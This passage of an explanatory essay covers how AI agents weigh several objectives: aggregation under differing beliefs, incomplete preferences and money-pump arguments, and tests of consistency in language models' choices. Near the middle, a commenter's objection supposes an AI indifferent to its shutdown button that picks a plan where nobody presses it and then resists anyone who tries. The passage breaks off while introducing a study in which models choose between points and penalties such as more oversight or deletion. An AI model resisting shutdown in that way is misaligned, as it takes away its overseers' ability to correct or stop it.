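where P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's actions so far, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she now expects. The machine works backwards from the last step, so each choice takes later ones into account.

The weights therefore shift towards whoever predicted the observations better. Suppose two people's weights start equal, and the machine sees something to which one person gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The weights are now 4 to 1, and a second observation with the same probabilities makes them 16 to 1. If two people always assign the same probabilities, their weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

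Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

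No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, seeing red changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake, in effect settling a bet between her and Bob.

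### Prior or updated beliefs

Once the cake looks red, Bob would rather split it. He agreed to the policy because of what he expected beforehand, so whether the policy is good depends on whether we judge it by people's initial beliefs or by what they know now.

This makes no difference for a single agent with fixed weights, one discount rate and objectives that are added together. Learning which situation it is in changes the agent's probabilities, but not the best option in each situation. It matters a great deal for Alice and Bob. Critch uses their original beliefs because he wants people to agree to share a machine in the first place. Two countries that can't agree on a policy, for instance, may build competing systems instead.

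But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the sensors. Someone who thought red and green were equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet and 20 from an even split, so the bet would look worse for both. The same is true for anyone who puts the chance of red between one-third and two-thirds. Pitis notes that such bargains turn out badly when the machine is better informed than the people it serves. He suggests trying to reconcile their beliefs, and points out that we could evaluate everyone's interests using the machine's own probabilities, which would keep the weights fixed.

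Critch's result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, because she should take his opinion into account. People may also lie about their beliefs to get a better deal.

Original beliefs are a reasonable standard for a contract between people who understand that they are betting. They make much less sense for a single agent's objectives, because safety and speed don't have beliefs. If the delivery robot uses one model to predict accidents and another to predict delays, and their traffic predictions conflict, the robot should try to work out which is right. It shouldn't give safety more weight just because the accident model has been predicting well.

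### Which changes are faults

| Why the weights seem to change | Does consistency allow it? | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the whole run, and the agent already has more of one objective | Requires it | Its total so far on each objective |
| The score depends on averages, and the agent recalculates partway through | Forbids it | The weights that support its plan, and its choices where options tie |
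| The objectives have different discount factors | Requires it | One number per objective, or the time elapsed if the factors are constant |
| The people it serves have different beliefs | Requires it if we judge by their original beliefs, and forbids it if we use one shared set | The probability each person gave to the observations |
| The weights drift within the range that supports the same choices | Permits it | Nothing about the past |
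| The date, the wording or the agent's mood changes, and nobody thinks it matters | Forbids it | Its weights |

An owner who can't give the agent the memory it needs may do better with a simpler goal. If the goal is a fixed weighted sum with one discount rate and one set of beliefs, the agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards.

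## Agents that have no settled weights

Suppose the delivery robot's owner is sure that the weight on safety should be between 0.2 and 0.8, but sees no reason to favour any figure in that range. He could give the robot the whole range and tell it to prefer one option to another only if the first scores higher under every weight in the range.

On the usual menu of A (10, 0), B (7, 7) and C (0, 10), this robot has no preference between any two routes. At a safety weight of 0.8, A scores 8, B scores 7 and C scores 2. At 0.2, A scores 2, B still scores 7 and C scores 8. Improving B to (7.5, 7.5) wouldn't make the robot prefer it, but improving it to (8.5, 8.5) would, because B would then score higher than A and C at every weight from 0.2 to 0.8. The robot only has to check the two ends of that range, since each score changes at a constant rate between them.

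These preferences are *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of options the robot neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops the completeness requirement from a standard set of axioms for rational choice. Preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms correspond to a convex set of expected utility functions instead of a single one. The robot's range of weights is a simple example of such a set.

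### Gaps and ties

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, distinguishes in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, so adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent prefer it. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not create one. In that case, the agent has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

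This is the *small-improvement argument*. If the egg and the album were equally good, anything better than the egg would also be better than the album. The egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone, so if the agent doesn't prefer it to the album, the egg and the album aren't equally good. The robot's preferences follow the same pattern. It prefers a route that scores (10.5, 0) to A, but it prefers neither route to B.

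Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) cites Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit for the test and applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He might still have no preference if he could do slightly more for the war effort. The choice might also still be hard if he could predict exactly what would happen to his mother and to the war. Wang says most philosophers in the field agree that ignorance isn't the whole difficulty, though a minority disagree. Ruth Chang holds that such options can stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, besides better, worse and equal.

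### How a gap could cost something

Thornley credits Chang with an argument that gaps lead to losses, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson later developed. With the egg and the album, it runs as follows:

1. An agent has the egg and a dollar. It prefers this to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them.
2. When an agent has no preference between two options, it may take either.
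3. What it may take depends only on the options still ahead of it, and not on those it has turned down.
4. It may therefore swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone.
5. It ends up a dollar poorer, even if it knew about both offers from the start.
6. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept losses like this, so it will have complete preferences.

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that mathematical theorems prove any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to lose out like this. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has completeness among its axioms and isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can exploit someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, put no limits on preferences. Wald's complete class theorem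 does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

The fungibility theorem, which isn't on Thornley's list, does link avoiding waste to weighting goals, but the agent doesn't need to have had those weights before it chose its policy.

Thornley rejects the third premise. An agent can adopt the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the egg and the dollar together, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

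Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between P, which is worse than X, and Q, which is worse than P. The rule forbids P, even though the agent prefers it to Q. But an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down, because both remaining options are worse. The proof assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive preferences, so that if Q is worse than P and P is worse than X, Q is worse than X.

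### Objections and a more precise rule

Commenters on the post found a fault in the rule as Thornley first stated it. Suppose an agent turns down a sure prize for a gamble it rightly prefers, and loses. If someone then offers it a slightly worse version of the prize, the rule would forbid it to accept, even though the offer is much better than what it has. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since it turned the option down.

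Another objection was that an agent can lose by missing free gains as well as by giving things away. An agent that made only trades it strictly preferred could avoid the original trap. But if it started with the egg alone, it would refuse to swap the egg for the album, even when it knew it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Thornley makes this criticism of an earlier proposal by the researcher John Wentworth.

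In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen deals with both kinds of loss by having the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The result holds as long as the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, even if they aren't transitive.

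### The same menu twice

If the robot with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 does two jobs and takes A on the first, it can take A or B on the second without waste. Taking C would bring its total to (10, 10), which is less on both goals than the (14, 14) it would have got by taking B twice.

Thornley's rule prevents this loss only if the robot applies it to totals for the day rather than to single routes. The rule then forbids C, because by taking A the robot turned down a chance of (14, 14). If the robot applies the rule to single routes, it allows C, because the robot turned down B on the first job and C is not worse than B.

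The robot must therefore remember its past choices, because otherwise the second job looks exactly like the first and C is still acceptable. Instead of a full record, it can store just the range of weights that support all its choices so far, and take any route that scores highest under some weight in that range. Taking A leaves the weights from 0.7 to 0.8. A scores highest under all of these, B ties with it at 0.7, and C never scores highest. If the robot takes B next, only 0.7 is left, so it can keep choosing freely between A and B but can never take C. Since there is always a single positive weight that supports all its choices, no other combination of routes dominates its total.

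This method works even when the second job comes as a surprise. Petersen's rule for surprises doesn't guarantee the same result, because it leaves out what the agent's other options might have led to. Under that rule, a robot that expected only one job has turned down (7, 7), not (14, 14). It could then take C, because (10, 10) is better than (7, 7). A robot with one fixed weight inside the range would avoid the loss without memory or foresight. An argument that covers only losses the agent can foresee leaves out this practical advantage of settled weights.

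A drawback of this method is that the range of weights keeps shrinking. Suppose the robot has taken A, and a new job offers (10, 0) or (7, 9). These tie at a weight of 0.75, so the robot is free to take either. But taking the first leaves weights from 0.75 to 0.8, and taking the second leaves those from 0.7 to 0.75. After enough different menus, the robot will behave almost exactly like one with a single fixed weight. One commenter objected to Thornley that an observer would eventually see an agent with complete preferences. Thornley conceded that this must happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said that it might take a very long time or never happen.

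Petersen tries to limit the effect. He proves that if no new outcomes appear, the agent's choices among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stay arbitrary. If new ones do appear, some choices still stay arbitrary, and their number depends on how many separate groups the outcomes form. For outcomes to form such groups, the agent must be able to compare any two in the same group and no two from different groups. The robot's outcomes don't divide up like this. Leaving the parcel at the depot, which scores (0, 0), is worse than both A and B, so it would have to share a group with both, but the robot can't compare A with B. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't apply to an agent with a range of weights.

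Petersen also argues that the shrinking is harmless. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking, but its choice was still arbitrary. This seems right for the robot's owner, provided he thinks every weight in the range is equally good.

This is less reassuring if the agent's lack of preference was meant to serve a purpose. Thornley hopes to build AI systems that have no preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button, and so no reason to interfere with it. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that such a system might start by picking a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then resist anyone who tried. It wouldn't help that the system could equally well have picked a different plan.

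### A committee of goals

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences in his essay *Why Subagents?*. He described an agent as a committee of goals, each of which can veto any change to what the agent has. A market is similar because its traders accept only exchanges that suit them. He argued that such a committee can avoid exploitation without maximising any single utility function.

Four years later he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that they share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

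| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers of a new topping, and they swap only if both prefer it to the one they have. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they allowed both swaps, they could go from mushroom to pepperoni, and each would gain 1.

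They could sign a contract to allow both swaps, but this would be unfair to David if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy. So they let chance decide which vetoes each of them gives up, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only effect is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. They conclude that agents with such gaps have a reason to commit to more complete preferences, and that an agent that wastes nothing must maximise some utility function.

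They describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and list several weak points. One is that David and John ignore the future when they swap pizzas but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Another is that the two have to agree on how likely each offer is.

The loss in this example comes from the veto, which makes the committee keep what it has whenever its members disagree. Petersen's agent doesn't have to follow this rule. If it knew the probabilities of the offers, it would compare plans at the start and reject the one that keeps every veto, because another plan has a higher expected value for both members. The two sides therefore recommend much the same behaviour and disagree mainly about how to describe it. Wentworth and Lorell would say the agent has completed its preferences, while Petersen would say it is carrying out one of several acceptable plans. Testing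 for waste can't show which description is right, since some set of weights fits the plan either way.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI systems cannot tell when two options are incommensurable, which the paper calls the *Identification Problem*. A system that maximises a weighted sum always ranks one option higher or ranks the two equally, so it never identifies a choice as hard. A system that lists the Pareto frontier can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, or from options that are easy to rank. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Nobody finds this choice hard, but neither option dominates the other if the cake counts as an objective.

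Wang doesn't think large language models are an exception, although they can readily describe a choice as hard. On this view, they imitate a decision-maker by predicting text and don't weigh objectives of their own. Measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options isn't enough to identify a hard choice either, because a system may also spread them evenly when it is uncertain or when the options are equally good.

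Three problems are supposed to follow. The first is that designers may have to enter precise weights when no precise weights are right. Even if experts agreed completely about ethics, and agreed that many different weights are acceptable, a system with one set of weights would misrepresent their view. This problem is the most serious of the three because it doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the system.

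People may also distrust a system that never finds a decision hard, just as they would worry about Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. Wang admits that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs with the same limitation, but thinks it matters more for AI systems, which people use more widely and supervise less closely.

The last problem is how to learn people's preferences from their choices. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deciding. Wang says that choices alone can't distinguish these cases. That is probably true of a single choice, but other evidence can help. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that data on the choices of a whole population can sometimes rule out that everyone has complete preferences. Their approach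 needs an instrumental variable, an outside factor unrelated to people's tastes, and they apply it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are and show how greater incompleteness would affect an investor's choices.

Wang suggests solving this with an *ensemble* of scoring models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The system prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and reports a hard choice if the models' top-scoring options differ. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person who can't decide to a jury whose members each have an acceptable ranking of the options.

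The robot with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 is an ensemble of this kind. With a single weight, no choice is hard. With every positive weight, the robot has no preference between two options unless one dominates the other, as when a system only lists the frontier. A limited range falls in between. For example, neither A nor a route that scores (9.9, 9) dominates the other, but every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 favours the new route by a wide margin. The robot still optimises at each weight, so the limitation Wang describes is a feature of particular designs and not of optimisation itself. But someone has to choose the ends of the range, and their exact values are no easier to justify than a single weight would be.

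### Is it a fault to pick arbitrarily?

According to Wang, a system that has recognised a hard choice can ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice. To *resolve* a choice is to form a preference by deliberating. Sartre's student, for example, might reconsider what matters to him and so become someone who wants to fight. Wang calls the inability of current AI systems to do this the *Resolution Problem*. Some can adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

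It isn't clear that anyone should want more than this. A system that could revise its objectives might come to pursue harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Some trade-offs between values should perhaps be left to people. Wang sees a possible advantage in being able to hold a system accountable for a choice it had resolved, but notes that most philosophers doubt AI systems can be accountable at all.

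Asking a person is often too slow, for instance in a moving car, so it matters in practice whether an agent may pick arbitrarily. Chang thinks there is always something wrong with picking arbitrarily between options that are on a par. Wang thinks it is fine for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for one like the student's.

For an agent with several objectives, whether drawing lots is harmless also depends on the other options available. Suppose the robot draws lots among A, B and C. Its expected score is about 5.7 for safety and 5.7 for speed, while B gives 7 for each with certainty. The robot should therefore prefer B to drawing lots, even though it doesn't prefer B to A or to C. If it draws lots between only A and B, its expected score is 8.5 for safety and 3.5 for speed, which no available option dominates. Drawing lots is therefore harmless if a single weight in the range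 ranks all the options in the draw joint best, as 0.7 does for A and B.

This reasoning judges a gamble by its expected scores, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences must judge gambles that way. Suppose a coin toss assigns A to one button and C to the other, without the robot seeing which is which, and the left button also adds half a point of safety. The left button has a higher expected score under every weight. But whichever way the coin landed, the robot has no preference between the outcomes the two buttons would give. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the left button in cases like this, because it offers the same chances of A and C with extra safety added to each. The opposing view allows the agent to choose either button.

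The repeated menu raises no such dispute. If the robot picks one of the three routes at random, separately for each of two jobs, it has a 22% chance of taking A once and C once, which gives a total certainly worse than taking B twice. Taking A on both jobs is arbitrary too, but no other total dominates it. The robot can justify using any weight in its acceptable range, but not switching weights between jobs.

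The same is true of several robots with one owner. If one always takes A and another always takes C, each is consistent, but together they waste as much as a single robot that alternates. To avoid this, they have to share the record of which weights are still consistent with all their choices.

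## Tests for inconsistent weighting and results from language models

An observer can check two of the delivery robot's choices by hand, comparing the ranges of weights that support them. For longer records or more objectives, a computer can run the same check with a *linear programme*, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

### Looking for one set of weights

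The unknowns are the weights, w₁ to wₙ, which must add up to 1. Whenever the agent chose an option x from a menu that also contained an option z, the weights have to satisfy

w₁(x₁ − z₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − zₙ) ≥ 0.

The programme then maximises the smallest weight. If that maximum is above zero, a single strictly positive weight vector supports every choice, so the choices are coherent. Otherwise they are incoherent.

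One slip in a thousand choices is enough to fail this test, so it helps to measure how badly the agent fails. For any set of weights, a choice's shortfall is the gap between its weighted score and the best score on the menu. If the robot takes A (10, 0) on one job and C (0, 10) on the other, then at equal weights each choice scores 5 and B (7, 7) scores 7. The total shortfall is 4, and no other weights make it smaller. Taking B twice would also have gained the robot 4 on both safety and speed. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest possible total shortfall always equals the largest amount the agent could have gained on every objective at once, if it can randomise.

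Checking choices in pairs is enough only when there are two objectives. Suppose the robot also wants to save battery power. On one job it gives up 3 points of safety for 2 of speed, on a second it gives up 3 of speed for 2 of battery power, and on a third it gives up 3 of battery power for 2 of safety. Some set of weights fits any two of these trades, but none fits all three, because together they leave the robot one point worse off on every objective. By Helly's theorem on convex sets, an observer has to check choices in groups of n to be sure that a single set of weights over n objectives fits them all.

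Passing the test on a short record is weak evidence of consistent weighting, because a robot that picked A, B or C at random on every job would pass unless it took both A and C. It would pass 78% of the time over two jobs, 26% over five and 3.5% over ten.

If no single set of weights fits all the choices, the observer can look for the smallest number of sets such that every choice fits at least one. If a robot chooses A, B and C on three jobs, the observer needs two sets, because a safety weight of 0.7 supports both A and B, and a weight of 0.3 supports C. The mathematician Gil Kalai and the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed a similar count in 2002 for rankings, which don't require numerical objectives.

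The number of sets of weights needed to explain an agent's choices is informative only when it is small compared with the number of choices, because otherwise each choice could be explained by its own weights. If two sets explain a hundred jobs, the observer can check which jobs each set fits. If one set fits a robot's morning jobs and the other fits its afternoon jobs, the robot has either a good reason for the change or a fault that its owner can find. If there is no pattern, the robot may be making random errors.

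### A test that any stable utility function can pass

Economists usually test only whether some fixed utility function, of any shape, could explain what a person bought at different prices. Suppose the robot, like a shopper with a budget, has 20 units of battery charge to divide between safety and speed on each job. On the first job, a point of safety takes 2 units and a point of speed takes 1. On the second job, these amounts are reversed. The robot chooses 8 points of safety and 4 of speed on the first job, then 4 of safety and 8 of speed on the second, so each time it chooses more of whichever takes more charge per point.

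Each choice uses 20 units of charge on its own job but would have used only 16 on the other. The robot therefore chose (8, 4) on one job when it could have had (4, 8) with charge to spare, and did the opposite on the other. This violates the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). An agent reveals a preference for x over y if it chose x when y was also within its budget, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that an agent that reveals a preference for x over y never chooses y when x would have used less of the budget than y did.

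According to Afriat's theorem, from 1967, an agent's choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amounts explains them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives a version that a computer can check. It looks for two numbers for each choice t, a utility uₜ and a positive multiplier λₜ, such that for every pair of choices s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

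Here pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the bundle xₛ would have cost than xₜ at the prices the agent faced when it chose xₜ. Multiplying those prices by λₜ gives the weight the agent puts on each good near that choice. The weights can differ between choices, as long as a single utility function accounts for the differences.

An agent with fixed positive weights always passes GARP, but an agent without them can pass too. On the two jobs with frontiers x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 10, the robot used the Nash bargaining rule and chose (5, 5) and (5, 2.5). These choices satisfy GARP because both maximize the same utility function, safety multiplied by speed. But they imply different weights on the two jobs. If safety and speed add up across jobs, the robot loses 2.5 points of speed with no gain in safety, and GARP doesn't detect this loss.

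The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how far an agent is from satisfying GARP. It treats a bundle as an available alternative only if that bundle would have required at most a fraction e of the budget the agent used, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the robot that chooses (8, 4) and (4, 8), the CCEI is 16/20, or 0.8. The robot could have had the same total safety and speed with a fifth less charge by swapping the two bundles between jobs.

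The index can miss a violation. Suppose the robot chose (10, 0) on a first job, where the frontier was x + y = 10, and (5, 2.5) on a second, where it was x + 2y = 10. It turned down (5, 2.5) on the first job, although that option was well inside the frontier, and turned down (10, 0) on the second, where that option was exactly on the frontier. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1 because even a tiny cut to the second budget puts (10, 0) out of reach. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget.

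A more serious problem is that GARP gets easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two budgets in which about 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. It also proves that, for a fixed number of choices and under mild conditions on prices, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. To violate GARP, an agent has to spend enough of its budget on particular goods at particular prices, and when there are many goods, nearly all the ways of spending a budget spread it too thinly for that. An agent with twenty objectives could therefore satisfy GARP without being very consistent.

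These limits apply to a 2023 experiment, described by Andrews, in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. But each decision involved only two goods, and there were fairly few budgets. The Nash bargaining rule would also produce a near-perfect CCEI.

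Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a change of role is a relevant difference between contexts. Andrews thinks it is natural to test a model within one role at a time. That makes sense for a model that is playing characters, but a company that uses the same model as both its "economist" and its "engineer", with one budget for both roles, has reason to test across roles too.

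### Telling noise from new weights

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different choices. To allow for this, a tester can fit a *logistic model*, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is

1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂)).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the first option's lead over the second on each objective, and b₁ and b₂ are coefficients that the tester estimates from many choices. The ratio of the coefficients gives the trade-off rate. The larger the coefficients are overall, the less noise there is in how the agent applies that rate.

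| Coefficients | Points of the second objective that are worth one point of the first | Chance of choosing an option that is one point better on the first and one point worse on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.6 | 2 | 65% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 2 | 57% |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.67 | 43% |

An agent that goes from the first row to the second makes more mistakes but keeps the same priorities, while one that goes from the first row to the third has changed its priorities. Extra noise brings every choice closer to even odds but never past them, so noise alone can't explain why an agent usually picks one option in one context and usually picks the other in a similar context.

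Both coefficients can halve without any change in priorities, so the tester has to compare the ratio of the coefficients between contexts. She also has to fit each context separately, because if the robot always takes A in the morning and C in the afternoon, its combined record looks like that of a robot that tosses a coin between A and C.

Hägele and colleagues measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's errors that comes from variance. This measure mostly concerns noise. They gave science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety to several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually repeating each question or task at least 30 times. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but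 less consistent on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers to the same question reduced the inconsistency. This would not help an agent whose weights depend on the question's wording, because all its answers to one wording would be skewed toward the same goal. Their measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, and a trade-off between two legitimate goals may not have one.

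### Stable rankings

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that language models have consistent preferences. The researchers drew up 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of states, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

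This is good evidence of stable rankings, but not of stable weights. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate score to each outcome, and those scores could reflect a weighted sum of objectives, a product of them, or something else. Even the robot that takes A and then C can have a consistent ranking on each job.

The way they combined answers also hides some inconsistency. They showed each pair of options in both orders and pooled the results, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. Pooling is sensible for recovering an underlying ranking from biased answers, but it is less helpful to an owner, whose model will usually see the options in only one order.

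Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closer to testing weights, because their options had numerical attributes. They asked twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and seven open-weight models, to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. For each portfolio, they gave the expected return (2% to 18%) and the standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures how much the return varies.

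| What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike, whatever their position | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score for ranking, though the paper's discussion of the results gives 0.957 as the minimum. Ten of the other eleven models scored above 0.957, so cycles were rare.

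The results for position are much worse. A score of zero means that when both portfolios were the same, the model almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But a model that strongly prefers the first letter may also choose by letter when two different portfolios are almost equally good. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the models are unstable when they are nearly indifferent, and in the other tests they removed the effect of position by presenting menus in more than one order and averaging the results. A model with a perfect score for ranking might therefore still rank the same portfolios differently if they were presented in a different order.

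A third portfolio that is worse than both the others gives a model no reason to favour either of them, but adding one changed the odds of choosing one over the other in every model. The lowest score, for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to the odds changing about fifteenfold. The highest, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a change of about 17%.

The odds can change in this way even if the weights don't. Suppose a model's coefficients doubled whenever it saw three options instead of two. Its odds would change on nearly every menu and it would score poorly, but it would still trade return against risk at the same rate. Buchanan and Foster's interpretation assumes that the overall size of the coefficients is the same on every menu, so their test can't distinguish a change in size from a change in weights. They report that the order of the models' preferences was relatively stable but their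 strength was not, which suggests noise more than new weights.

The estimates of each model's attitude to risk separate two quantities. The first, β, is the rate at which the model trades return for lower risk, where a portfolio's value is its expected return minus β times its expected squared return. The second, κ, is how strongly the model's choices respond to that value. Across the twelve models, κ varied almost fortyfold and β nearly fourfold.

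Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 both have a β of about 0.003, but κ is 0.632 for the larger and 0.311 for the smaller. They have the same priorities, but the smaller one is about half as decisive, as in the first two rows of the table of coefficients. Google's Gemma 2 has a κ of 0.249, close to the smaller Qwen's, but its β is 0.008. Based on their β, the Qwen models would favour a portfolio that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35% over one that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, while Gemma would favour the safer portfolio.

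Each model may be consistent by itself, but an investor who split her decisions evenly between Qwen and Gemma would have the same problem as the owner of two robots that always take different routes.

### Fitted weights and stated reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted weights to four attributes at once. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Other sets concerned public policy and software. Neither option ever dominated the other. They tested four models, each with more and with less reasoning. They fitted each model's weights to its choices on 400 problems and tested those weights on another 100. They presented each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and of the options, and ran each version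 three times.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight was about 11 percentage points less accurate, so the models gave some attributes more weight than others. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases.

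Fixed weights predicted four choices in five, and noise in the choices limits how much better any weights could do. When Freedman and Toni compared the twelve runs of a problem two at a time, the choices matched only 73.3% of the time. If that figure holds for the test problems in general, a rule that makes one prediction per problem can't be right much more than 84% of the time. Fixed weights therefore seem to account for most of what is predictable.

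The cause of the remaining disagreement is less clear, because the twelve runs combine repetitions of the same prompt with changes in its order. If repetitions of one version disagree as often as different versions do, the disagreement is noise. If the three runs of each version agree but the versions differ, order is affecting the choice. Freedman and Toni fitted one set of weights to all the versions together, but one could use the same data to fit each version separately and compare the trade-off rates.

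They also asked the models to name the attribute that mattered most. The named attribute matched the most influential one under the fitted weights only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred in near-ties, where two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, the named attribute differed from the most influential one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap.

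To test whether the fitted weights or the model's stated reasons were the better guide to its choices, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two differed and removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute identified by the fitted weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. More reasoning usually improved the match between stated and fitted reasons. For policy choices, the match rose from 55% to 75% for GPT-5-nano but fell from 66% to 46% for Ministral-3-14B, which used a separately trained version for its reasoning setting.

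An owner who wants to know how a model weighs its objectives should therefore look at its choices and be cautious about its explanations. Freedman and Toni cite a study by Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent models' values appeared depended strongly on how researchers elicited those values. This is a reason to be careful with broad claims about models' value systems, such as those in *Utility Engineering*.

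### Responses to rising stakes

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a much less favourable conclusion than Mazeika and colleagues. They had eight models play a game in which the player picks 1, 2 or 3, scores that many points and tries to get the highest total. But picking 3 brought a consequence for the model, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each severity level 50 times.

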